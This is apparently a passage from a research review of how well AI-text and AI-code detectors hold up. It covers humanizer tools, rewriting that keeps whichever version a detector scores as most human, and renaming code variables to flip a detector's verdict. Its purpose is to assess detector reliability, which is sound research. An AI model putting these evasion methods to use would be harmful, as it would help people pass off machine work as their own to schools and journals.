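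Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten combinations. DistilBERT again did worst, with its detection rate falling from 99.5% to 67.5% on the collection it was trained on. The other four networks still flagged 85% to 92% of the heavily rewritten answers. Those rates overstate how well some of the networks did, because those networks also gave high scores to a lot of human text. The heavy version had also gone through the model twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the harsher instructions from that of the second pass.

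The same rewrite can help one detector and hurt another. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, ran machine-written drafts based on US government texts through an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters. Humanizing raised the AUROC of two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65 and Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69. They also asked Jev, a general-purpose AI model, to judge who had written each text. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86, still the highest of the five detectors they tried.

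### Rewriting guided by a detector's scores

The rewriting model in Baidya and colleagues' test had no information about what the detectors respond to, so it could remove habits that people associate with chatbots and leave the ones a detector uses. A detector's scores provide that information. A program that produces several versions of a passage and keeps the one that scores as most human can remove the traces the detector uses without anyone knowing what they are.

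Choosing among several rewrites can greatly increase the chance of evading a detector. Suppose each rewrite of a text has a 20% chance of passing as human. If the rewrites were independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real rewrites of the same text resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, but it doesn't require a better rewriting model.

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* that text rewritten under the guidance of one detector also tends to evade others. Keeping a detector private therefore offers limited protection. The result makes sense if detectors learn similar differences between human and chatbot prose. In most cases, their method sharply reduced detection with little or no loss of quality. Using a detector to guide rewriting doesn't defeat every detector, however. Masrour and colleagues trained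 a humanizer on examples that had fooled their own detector, but the version of the detector they had retrained on humanized text still caught 93% of the humanizer's output.

### Two tests with opposite results

Jabarian and Imas ran all the machine passages from their 2025 study through a humanizer called StealthGPT and scored them again. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 study from the University of Notre Dame, used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, on research abstracts. The study started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: an edit of the abstract alone, an edit informed by the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. The ranges below cover genres and models in the 2025 test, and abstracts from two periods (2013–2015 and 2023–2025) in the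 2026 test.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Humanizer | StealthGPT, default mode | Undetectable AI, version 11 |
| Pangram version | Interface of May 2025 | 3.2 |
| Machine texts | 7,968 passages in six genres | 1,926 abstracts, two thirds of them edits of human ones |
| Threshold | Not stated for this test | 0.5 |
| Missed by Pangram before humanizing | 0–2% | 13–19% |
| Missed by Pangram after humanizing | 0–5% | 97–98% |
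| Missed by GPTZero before humanizing | 0–7% | 38–44% |
| Missed by GPTZero after humanizing | 26–77% | 96% |

The two studies agree fairly well about GPTZero, which lost much of its ability to detect machine text in both. GPTZero has complained that Jabarian and Imas read the wrong field, and this objection may also apply to their humanizer test. Only Jabarian and Imas tested Originality.ai, which missed 2% to 21% of humanized text. The studies disagree mainly about Pangram.

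Text length doesn't explain it. The abstracts averaged 180 words before humanizing, slightly fewer than the blog posts in the 2025 test, and Pangram missed at most 2% of the humanized blog posts from any model.

The threshold also explains little. If Jabarian and Imas used the thresholds they had fitted to each genre, Pangram's were above 0.999 for novels and résumés, far stricter than 0.5, and it still missed no humanized text in those genres. The fitted thresholds for short reviews were below 0.01, which could have made Pangram look better. In the 2026 test, Pangram's average score for recent abstracts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 after humanizing, so moderately lowering the threshold from 0.5 would probably not have helped much.

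The edited human abstracts explain why Pangram missed so many texts before humanizing, since it missed only 3% of the abstracts that Gemini had written from the article. But they can't explain why it missed so many afterwards. Pangram caught 3.4% of all the humanized versions of recent abstracts. Abstracts written from the article made up a third of those versions, so even if every text Pangram caught came from that group, it caught only about 10% of the group.

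Pangram's version is an unlikely explanation for the gap of more than ninety percentage points between the two studies, since the newer version did worse. The humanizer is a better explanation, but the difference between the two brands isn't enough to account for the gap. In August 2025, Pangram reported catching 95.6% of StealthGPT's output and 90.3% of Undetectable AI's, the lowest figure among the 20 tools it tested. These are the vendor's own numbers, but they suggest a difference of only about five points. Undetectable AI may have changed between Pangram's benchmark and the 2026 test. The genre may also have mattered, because Pangram missed scientific prose more often than any other kind in Epoch AI's imitation test.

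Later evidence makes it even harder to rank the tools. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11, and StealthGPT's a 60% probability. The leaderboard used texts such as essays, blog posts and emails, so the difference in genre could explain part of the reversal. The detectors may also have become better at detecting Undetectable AI's output in the meantime. Either way, the 2025 study doesn't establish that Pangram is robust to humanizers in general, nor does the 2026 study establish that it fails against them.

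The Notre Dame researchers also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, though they found that the abstracts were longer and less varied in vocabulary. Masrour and colleagues had put an earlier version of Undetectable AI in their bottom tier because it wrote at an elementary school level and made typos. Pangram claims that its detector catches humanized text more easily when it is fluent, and that most of what it misses is too garbled to pass a human reader. If that was true of the abstracts, an editor would have rejected many of those that the detector let through.

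The researchers also humanized the original abstracts. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the humanized originals and 3.4% of the humanized machine versions. At that threshold, its verdict gave practically no information about which texts people had originally written.

### Human text that a model has rewritten

People also use chatbots to improve text they wrote themselves. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) built a benchmark to separate this case from ordinary machine writing. They collected 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally among news articles, stories and web pages. Four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic as each original, rewrote the human original, and rewrote their own text. For both rewrites, the models were told to preserve the meaning while changing the wording and sentence structure where possible.

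At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the text that models wrote directly, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2%. After the same model rewrote its own text, they still caught 83.0% and 78.3%. But they caught only 15.1% and 30.8% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. RADAR's developers trained it to resist paraphrasing, but its detection rate fell from 66.8% on direct text to 12.2% on rewritten human text.

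Rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, since machine text went through almost the same process and remained fairly easy to detect. The human content probably matters, for the same reason as in the capybara problem. A faithful rewrite keeps the writer's names, facts and order of ideas, many of which a language model would not have predicted. Perrone and Romano caution that they haven't isolated the effect of human content, because the two kinds of rewrite also differed in how much they changed the text.

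Newer models may make the problem worse for perplexity-based detectors. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models rewrite 38 government passages in a deliberately stereotyped chatbot style. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing and means it usually rated a rewrite as more human than an original passage.

Commercial trained detectors flag such text much more often. In the Notre Dame study, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini edited them without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, but Pangram had flagged 15% of these abstracts before any editing, so some of their authors may already have used AI.

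Whether these flags are correct depends on what "AI-generated" means. Perrone and Romano distinguish the origin of a text's content from the origin of its wording. In their rewrites of human text, a person supplied the content and a model supplied most of the wording. A magazine that promises its readers human prose could reasonably reject such a text, but a teacher who wants to know whether students can build an argument might accept it, especially from someone writing in a second language. A detector analyzes only the wording, so the teacher can't use it to find out who supplied the content.

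Researchers have labelled such text in different ways. Masrour and colleagues counted human essays as human even after a humanizer had rewritten them, because they wanted their detector to ignore the effects of humanizing. The Notre Dame researchers report their results under both labels. Pangram flagged 64% of their edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and these are false positives if the abstracts count as human work with permitted help. If the abstracts count as AI text, Pangram missed the other 36%. Perrone and Romano discuss a proposal to count a document as AI text when its share of machine-written tokens exceeds a set threshold. This would at least make results comparable, but it wouldn't show whether the model contributed any ideas, since a model can replace nearly every word of a text without adding one.

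It seems best to treat machine-rewritten human text as a separate category. Detectors currently create a bad incentive under a rule that allows polishing but forbids ghostwriting. Students who have a chatbot polish their own work are at high risk of being flagged, while those who have it write everything and then use an effective humanizer are at low risk. The Notre Dame researchers warn against treating the two rates as the same kind of error, because they rest on opposite definitions of AI text. They also note that their editing instructions went beyond correcting grammar, so the figures don't apply to a simple grammar check.

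### Errors that humanizers introduce

Humanizing can change a text's content. Jabarian and Imas reprint a machine-written news story about a bill that failed a vote in the North Dakota Senate. StealthGPT's version names a state employee who does not appear in the original and attributes the bill's failure partly to "a recent court loss".

Wang and colleagues measured how often such changes happen, using the October 2026 leaderboard, for which each of the 11 commercial humanizers had rewritten the same 33 machine-written texts, producing 363 outputs. A program extracted numbers, dates, names of people and organizations, and quotations of at least three words from each source text, then checked whether they still appeared in the rewrites. Only 20 of the source texts contained any of these details.

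Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 7 to 13 of the 20 texts. StealthGPT and Undetectable AI both did so in 11. The tools altered quotations most often, with every tool changing at least 11 of the 15. Each tool also lost between 2 and 13 of the 56 numbers and up to 8 of the 23 names.

The figures for quotations overstate the damage. Nine of the 15 quoted passages were text such as sample phrases for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording those doesn't make a text false. In the other six, the program counted even a change from "did not" to "didn't" as an alteration. Excluding quotations, the share of texts with a changed or missing detail ranged from 11% to 58%, and was at least 20% for 10 of the 11 tools. There were too few texts per tool for these figures to be precise enough to rank the products.

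Two AI systems checked samples of the program's work, with no human review, and the stricter check judged 26 of 31 flagged changes to be real. The program also missed some errors. One humanizer changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, but the program counted the detail as preserved because it found the number 2 elsewhere in the text.

Humanizers that evaded detectors better tended to preserve fewer details, but the correlation was too uncertain to establish a trade-off (−0.46, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). Wang and colleagues also tested four versions of the open humanizer on 90 drafts based on US government texts, which were different from the texts on the leaderboard. The versions altered at least one detail in 12% to 19% of the drafts and kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. Although instructed to leave quotations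 unchanged, they reworded at least 12 of the 18, most of them statements by named people.

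## Code made to look like a human programmer's

A humanizer can reword almost every sentence of an essay, but it can disguise machine-written code only in ways that keep the program working. The same constraint leaves detectors with less evidence. Trained detectors make few errors on the kinds of code they were trained on. On unfamiliar code, they fail mainly by flagging human work as machine-written, whereas humanizers mostly cause prose detectors to miss machine text.

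Much of the recent evidence comes from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. For Task 13 in 2026, teams had to build detectors of machine-written code.

### The choices left to a programmer

The grammar of a programming language dictates many of the tokens in a program. After "for w in", for example, the next tokens are usually the name of a list and a colon. Such tokens are predictable to a language model in both human and machine code, so they give a perplexity-based detector little evidence of who wrote the program. Many programmers also run a formatter, a tool that sets indentation, spacing and line breaks to a fixed standard, which removes further differences. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose AI detectors did little better than chance on code.

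Short programs leave even fewer choices. For example, there are only a few sensible ways to add up a list of numbers. When Chauhan and Nur cut their detector's input from 512 tokens of each sample to 64, its accuracy on familiar code fell from 99.3% to 94.7%.

The two invented Python functions below both return the longest word in a list. The first is terse, and the second resembles a typical chatbot answer.

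```python
def longest(ws):
    best = ""
    for w in ws:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
    return best
```

```python
def find_longest_word(words: list[str]) -> str:
    """Return the longest word in the list."""
    # Handle the empty list
    if not words:
        return ""

    longest_word = ""

    # Compare each word with the longest one so far
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(longest_word):
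            longest_word = word

    return longest_word
```

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 6 | 14 |
| Blank lines | 0 | 3 |
| Comment lines | 0 | 2, plus a description at the top |
| Type hints | 0 | 2 |
| Average length of the names | 3.5 characters | 9.5 characters |
| Loops and conditions | 2 | 3 |

The extra condition in the second version is redundant, since the function would return an empty string for an empty list without it. Detectors can also measure the depth of the syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest inside one another. Here the depth is the same, because both functions put a condition inside a loop. A formatter would not remove any of the differences in the table, but a person could remove them all in a minute without changing what the function does.

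In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) started with about 30 features of this kind and kept only two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. Measures of structure, such as the number of decision points per function, gave a weaker signal or reflected quirks of the training data.

Comments aren't a dependable signal either. In one example from Chauhan and Nur, their detector flagged a human's one-line function with no comments as machine-written. In another, it classified a GPT-4 function with chatty comments as human, apparently because the comments resembled a programming tutorial. A rule that treats comments as a sign of machine authorship would have classified both correctly. How a trained detector interprets a signal depends on the code it was trained on.

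### Humanized code in the Droid study

Someone who wants machine-generated code to look human can prompt a model to write in a human style or train it to do so. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Droid*. They collected 1.06 million code samples in seven languages (C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python) from three domains: general software, solutions to competitive programming problems, and code for research and data science. The machine-generated samples came from 43 models, most of which the researchers could run on their own computers.

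The collection has four classes. The human code comes from public sources such as GitHub and programming contests. To get machine code, the researchers gave models a problem statement, a comment describing a function, or an instruction that another model had derived from a human program. The last method works much like the mirrors used to train prose detectors. They also had models invent tasks for imaginary programmers, so that some machine samples had no human original. In the machine-refined class, a model continued a person's program, filled a gap in it or rewrote it.

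The fourth class is humanized code, which the study calls adversarial. For about half of it, the researchers told models in various ways to write like a human. For the rest, they trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on 157,000 pairs of human and machine answers to the same task. This training, called preference tuning, raises the probability of the human answer relative to the machine one. Like the training on novelists' books described earlier, it changes the model's weights, but it teaches the model to imitate human code in general rather than one person's style.

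The next table gives the results on human and humanized code. GPTSniffer and CoDet-M4 are trained code detectors, while M4 was built for prose.

| Detector | Human code wrongly flagged | Humanized code caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 16% | 48% |
| GPTSniffer | 35% | 49% |
| M4 | 60% | 73% |
| CoDet-M4 | 62% | 63% |
| GPTZero | 47% | 10% |
| GPTSniffer, retrained on Droid | 3% | 55% |
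| M4, retrained on Droid | 9% | 67% |
| CoDet-M4, retrained on Droid | 4% | 51% |
| DroidDetect-Base | 7% | 92% |
| DroidDetect-Large | 2% | 92% |

M4 caught more humanized code than any other existing detector, but only because it flagged most code of any kind. CoDet-M4 flagged human and humanized code at nearly the same rate, so it could not tell them apart. The paper that introduced it, *CoDet-M4* (2025), had reported that the detector distinguished human from machine code effectively, including on unfamiliar models and languages. GPTZero flagged human code nearly five times as often as humanized code, though the researchers tested it on only some of the samples because they had to pay for access.

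The existing detectors also struggled with machine code that nobody had humanized. Orel and colleagues report these results as F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged samples that really are machine-made:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Each score is an average of the scores for each class, weighted by class size. Over the three domains, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.68 at telling human from machine code, and the other four existing detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.57. DroidDetect-Large, the study's own detector, scored 0.97. Adding machine-refined code as a third class lowered its score to 0.89.

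Retraining the three older networks on Droid's data greatly reduced their false positives, but they still caught only 51% to 67% of the humanized code. DroidDetect, which had seen humanized samples in training, caught 92%. Orel and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of such data fixes the problem. That is probably right for the humanized code they tested, but DroidDetect is also built on a different network from the older detectors, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the humanized examples. The humanized test samples were made by the same methods as the training samples, so DroidDetect might still miss code from a model tuned differently.

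### Small edits that flip a verdict

Renaming a single variable can reverse a detector's verdict. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined CodeGPTSensor, a detector trained on Java and Python functions. It correctly classified one Java function as written by a language model, with 99.99% confidence. After the researchers renamed a loop counter from "j" to "n", it classified the function as written by a person, with 99.95% confidence. In another function, replacing a loop with an equivalent kind had the same effect.

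Yin and colleagues then built a program that searches for such edits. It renames variables and swaps constructs for equivalents, which leaves the code's behaviour intact, and favours versions that lower the detector's confidence in the right answer while changing little else. The researchers ran the search on a tenth of the training set, then trained the detector further on a mixture of 70% original and 30% edited samples. They call the resulting detector CodeGPTSensor+.

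| Test code | Accuracy, CodeGPTSensor | Accuracy, CodeGPTSensor+ |
|---|---|---|
| Java, unedited | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Python, unedited | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Java, edited | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python, edited | 26.0% | 96.9% |

The original detector failed differently in each language. In Java, it caught only 6.5% of the edited machine code. In Python, it still caught 69%, but its precision and accuracy together imply that it also flagged nearly all the edited human code. Small edits can therefore cause a detector to flag honest work as machine-written. The search program was designed to find such edits, so a student's ordinary revisions would presumably cause false positives far less often.

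The adversarial training barely reduced performance on unedited code. But the same search program produced the edited samples for both training and testing, so the figures don't show how CodeGPTSensor+ would handle other changes, such as a complete rewrite by a language model.

Many programming courses use plagiarism checkers, which look for suspicious similarities between students' programs. Sağlam and Schmid (2025) explain in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that the most common kind discards names before comparing programs, so renaming a variable doesn't fool it. Changing a program's structure, however, lowers the similarity. Sağlam and Schmid tested two defences against such changes on the checker JPlag. The defences widened the median gap in similarity between copied and independent programs by up to 99.65 percentage points when the copier had inserted useless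 statements, but by at most 19 points when an AI had disguised the copy.

A checker has a more basic problem with a solution that a chatbot writes from scratch, because there may be no original to match it against. The same defences improved the identification of AI-generated programs by 8.92 points, although they were not designed for this.

### Unfamiliar languages and domains

Detectors can also do worse on code that hasn't been humanized if it differs from their training data. In the Droid study, a detector trained only on general software scored an F1 of 0.99 on new samples of general software but 0.54 on competition code. One trained only on competition code scored 0.98 on competition code and 0.50 on general software. Changing the programming language lowered scores less, and detectors trained on a single language averaged 0.87 to 0.90 over all the languages tested.

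Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended the Droid collection into *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of 2 million samples from 77 models in nine languages. In its first task, detectors train on competition code in Python, Java and C++. They must then separate human from machine code in a test set that also includes other languages, research code and general software.

The benchmark scores detectors by macro-F1, which gives the human and machine classes equal weight. The scores of its trivial baselines imply that about 78% of the test samples were human. A detector that flags every sample as machine-written has a precision of 0.22 and a detection rate of 1, so its F1 for machine code is 0.36. Its F1 for human code is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.18. Random guessing gives 0.46.

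None of the detectors the researchers trained did better than guessing. The best neural network scored 0.34, and a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.43. Every detector that used features of the syntax tree scored 0.18, so they had evidently learned to flag everything.

| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar domain, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar domain, new language | 0.42 |
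| New domain, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New domain, new language | 0.21 |

As in the Droid study, a new domain hurt detectors' performance more than a new language did. Orel and colleagues note that research code often has extensive comments, while solutions to competition problems have few. A detector trained on competition code may therefore mistake another kind of programmer's habits for a machine's. Some human samples fooled every detector, but no machine sample did. When the researchers read those human samples, they found no consistent signs of chatbot style.

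General-purpose chatbots did better on this task without any training for it. On a 5% sample of the data, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 when told to reason step by step, which is still far too low to justify accusing anyone. Desai and colleagues found chatbots competitive on prose too.

The SemEval competition used a similar design and drew on the same collection. About 91% of its 500,000 training samples were in Python, and all were competitive-programming code. The test set added five languages and two domains. Chauhan and Nur classify a third of its samples as mixtures of code and ordinary text, which the training set lacked. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT network, scored a macro-F1 of 0.31.

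*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports results for three language models of different sizes, all fine-tuned for the task.

| Fine-tuned model | Macro-F1 on familiar code | Macro-F1 on the competition's test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.789 |

The three score almost the same on familiar code. As Ren and colleagues found for prose, near-perfect results on familiar samples are little guarantee of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The larger models may do better on unfamiliar code because their earlier training covered more languages and kinds of software, but a score of 0.789 still leaves many errors.

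The competition was hard for the other entrants too. Ispas and Nisioi (*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) came sixth of 81 with a score of 0.737. Creo, Nair and colleagues (*COODetect at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) reached 0.602 by adjusting the scores separately for each programming language. Yotkova and colleagues scored 0.674 with their two comment features and a few simple rules, which put them in the top 15%. They had also tried GraphCodeBERT, a network trained on code, but its score fell from 0.98 on familiar samples to 0.25 on a small test subset.

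One of Yotkova and colleagues' rules flagged any sample with the name of the programming language alone on a line, a remnant of the formatting that chatbots put around code. About 5,000 training samples had this mark. Compared with labelling everything human, the rule raised macro-F1 by 0.05. Such a line can stop the program from running, so a student would probably delete it before handing in the code, and part of the score may not carry over to real submissions.

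Several entries also show that false positives were the main problem. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, caught 88% of the machine code, but their precision was only 22%, so nearly four out of five samples they flagged were written by humans. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, raised their best detector's score from 0.48 to 0.70 without retraining it, by flagging a sample only if the detector gave it a 100% probability of being machine-written. The detector had evidently ranked the samples fairly well but given them all too high a probability because the code was unfamiliar.

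This fix requires knowing that the scores have shifted. A school that sets its threshold on one course's assignments and then uses the detector on another's could accuse many students before anyone notices the shift.

### Humanized and mixed code in AICD Bench

*AICD Bench* also tests whether detectors can separate human, machine, hybrid and humanized code. The best network, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.62 over the four classes. Each row of the table shows how ModernBERT labelled the samples of one class.

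| True class | Labelled human | Labelled machine | Labelled hybrid | Labelled humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Machine | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Hybrid | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Humanized | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

Only 7.3% of the humanized code passed as human, which fits Droid's finding that training on such code helps a great deal. But the network also flagged 23.3% of the human code for signs of machine generation, so it would be unusable in a classroom at this setting.

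The humanized samples in the test set were probably also easier to classify than the human ones. Half the test set came from two outside collections that supplied only human and hybrid code, so the humanized samples must have come from the same sources as the training data. Orel and colleagues found that the network made most of its errors on the outside material, especially on hybrid code that it misclassified as fully machine-made.

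In SemEval's version of this task, Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a macro-F1 of 0.686. When they analysed their detector on Droid's test data, hybrid code was again the hardest class, and the detector most often confused it with machine code. Teachers who allow some help from AI most need to tell these two classes apart.

### Newer models and coding agents

Code detectors presumably lose accuracy as developers release new models, but none of these studies measured how fast. That would require running the same version of a detector on the output of successive models. For prose, we at least know that Pangram dropped to 34% on GPT-5.4. GPTSniffer, which was trained on ChatGPT's code, did badly in the Droid study, but Droid also included languages and domains that were not in GPTSniffer's training data, so the age of that data may not be the cause.

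The closest evidence comes from another *AICD Bench* task, in which detectors name the family of models that produced a piece of code. The average macro-F1 was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for other models from the same families. With twelve possible answers, random guessing scores 0.057. Learning one model's style therefore seems to give a detector little help even with other models in the same family, though a detector that can't name the family could still recognise the code as machine-made.

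On this task, ModernBERT labelled as human 0.6% of the code from OpenAI's models, 8.1% of the code from Gemini models and 47.6% of the code from StarCoder models. The StarCoder family includes several base models trained mostly on open-source human code, so the result matches what Xu and colleagues found for prose. ModernBERT also recognised 99.6% of the human code, which suggests that false positives can be rare when a detector has trained on all the languages in the test.

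The models in these tests are old by current standards. Droid left out reasoning models because of the cost. *AICD Bench* added some, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but its OpenAI samples came only from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and its eleven model families don't include Anthropic's Claude.

Code written by agents is even further from what the benchmarks cover. An agent may edit several files of an existing project, run the tests and revise its work, whereas Droid and *AICD Bench* consist of separate samples of 6 to 300 lines. An agent that follows the conventions of the surrounding files is in effect imitating samples of human work, which raised miss rates in prose. The resulting files also mix human and machine lines, like the hybrid code that detectors handle worst. Chauhan and Nur list production software and multi-file projects among the cases where their detector's accuracy is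 unknown.

The evidence is also thinner than for prose in other ways. Droid, *AICD Bench* and the SemEval task share much of their data and several of their researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests. Most of the results are F1 scores, not detection rates at a fixed, low false positive rate. GPTZero was the only commercial product in the Droid comparison, so none of this evidence compares several products on the same code, as Jabarian and Imas did for prose.

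The human labels are also less certain for code than for prose. Emi and Spero trained Pangram on texts from before ChatGPT, but Droid's human code includes work from after AI coding assistants became popular, so some of it may be mislabelled machine code. Orel and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by removing the 7% of human samples about which a trained detector was least certain, then training again. This improved their results slightly, but it could also remove unusual human code, the kind detectors most need to learn.

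## What happens to a detector when new language models are released

A detector can fail on text from a new language model even when nobody is trying to evade detection, because each model has its own preferred words and habits. The detector keeps working if the new model writes much like the models in the detector's training data, but text from a model that writes differently can pass as human.

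In *Large Language Model Turnover*, Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno compared how GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the same 40 scientific abstracts. GPT-5 used more em dashes than the original in 13 abstracts, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 abstracts, compared with 7 for GPT-5. The models also shared some habits, such as using "findings" more often than the original, which each did in about a third of the abstracts.

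A detector that had learned from Llama 4 Maverick's text to treat a missing "we" as a sign of AI writing would find that cue of little use on GPT-5's text. Some patterns even reverse, as Druck found with GPT-6 Astra, which uses few em dashes.

Ren and colleagues trained small detectors on sentences from one language model and tested them on sentences from another. The detectors almost always caught more than 89% of sentences from the model they were trained on. But a detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detection rates fell less when both models belonged to Google's Gemini family.

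### A test with 23 model versions

These comparisons show that detectors can fail on an unfamiliar model, but not how often a new release causes a failure. Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment addresses that question. It started with 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in PNAS, a leading general science journal, with 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences.

Twenty-three model versions then rewrote every abstract. Fourteen were from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, released between June 2023 (GPT-4) and August 2026 (Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download). The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude models as a precaution because of the company's requirements for using Claude's output.

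Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them, which produced 91,953 usable rewrites. The researchers converted quotation marks, dashes and symbols to the same plain format in the human and machine texts so that a detector couldn't tell them apart by details such as curly quotation marks.

Every detector was a copy of the neural network RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 3,164 human abstracts and one machine rewrite of each. The detectors differed only in which model versions had written the rewrites. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts, then tested the detector on rewrites of 791 papers it had not trained on. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the papers and averaged the results.

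This design favours the detectors, because the test texts were of the same kind, and from the same journal, as the training texts. When the same model version produced the training and test rewrites, the median detection rate was 99.9%. Rewritten abstracts are therefore detectable in principle, and a sharp drop in detection on another version's rewrites must come from differences between the models.

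### Detectors trained only on earlier versions

Text from a new model arrives before developers have had time to train a detector on it. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors for a given version only on text from the same company's earlier versions. They could do this for 20 of the 23 versions, since the other three were each company's oldest.

The detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models, with a median of 95.4%. They caught 94.7% for Qwen3 and 99.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, although each had a new architecture. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. GPT-5 was the first version of a new generation, and Muse-Glimmer was the first openly released model in Meta's new Muse family.

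After dropping at GPT-5, detection rose back to 85.5% on the next version, GPT-5.1. By then the training data included GPT-5, though it was just one of seven versions and supplied only about 450 of the 3,164 rewrites.

The researchers checked whether the two collapses depended on their choices. The table shows the detection rate under several variations for detectors trained only on earlier versions.

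| Variation | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (1% false positives) | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| 5% false positives | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5% false positives | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Detector that uses only word frequencies | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Smaller experiment, same rewriting instructions | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Smaller experiment, first alternative instructions | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Smaller experiment, second alternative instructions | 7.9% | 7.1% |

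Detection rates collapse in every row. Allowing five times as many false positives roughly doubles the detection rate for GPT-5, but the detector still misses 86% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The three smaller experiments used about an eighth as many papers, which weakened all the detectors. But detectors trained on the new version itself still caught 75% to 99% of its rewrites in these experiments, so a shortage of data explains only a small part of the loss.

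Training on more companies' models wouldn't have prevented the failure on GPT-5 either. A detector trained on all 11 versions released before it, including those from Meta and Alibaba, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites.

Zero-shot detectors don't avoid the problem either, although they have no training examples to become outdated. Binoculars caught 30.3% of Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites, its best result, but only 0.5% of Muse-Glimmer's. It caught 9.4% of the rewrites by the last version of GPT-4o and none of GPT-5's. These rates are all low, probably because zero-shot detectors are poor at recognising human text that a model has rewritten, as Perrone and Romano found. The models' age doesn't explain the differences, since Binoculars caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest model in the study.

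### Detectors that are never updated

A school or journal may keep using a detector for years without retraining it. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this by training a detector on each company's oldest version and testing it on all the later ones. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, but the one trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which Alibaba released almost two years later.

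They also trained a detector on each of the 23 versions and tested it on all the others. The table gives some of the results, with the time between the releases of the training version and the test version.

| Trained on | Tested on | Time between releases | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 6 days | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 23 months | 86% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 33 months | 0.2% |
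| GPT-5.6 (any of three versions) | GPT-4 | 36 months | 0.2% or less |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies, but in one study a detector trained on text from one recognised text from the other almost perfectly. Models released around the same time often write alike, whichever company made them. This may be because companies adopt similar training methods and data at about the same time, though the study didn't test this explanation.

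The last row shows that detectors can fail on older models as well as newer ones. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's rewrites. Some people keep using older models, and journals may want to check papers from several years ago. A detector trained only on the latest chatbots could miss much of the AI-written text in both cases.

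### Measuring differences in vocabulary

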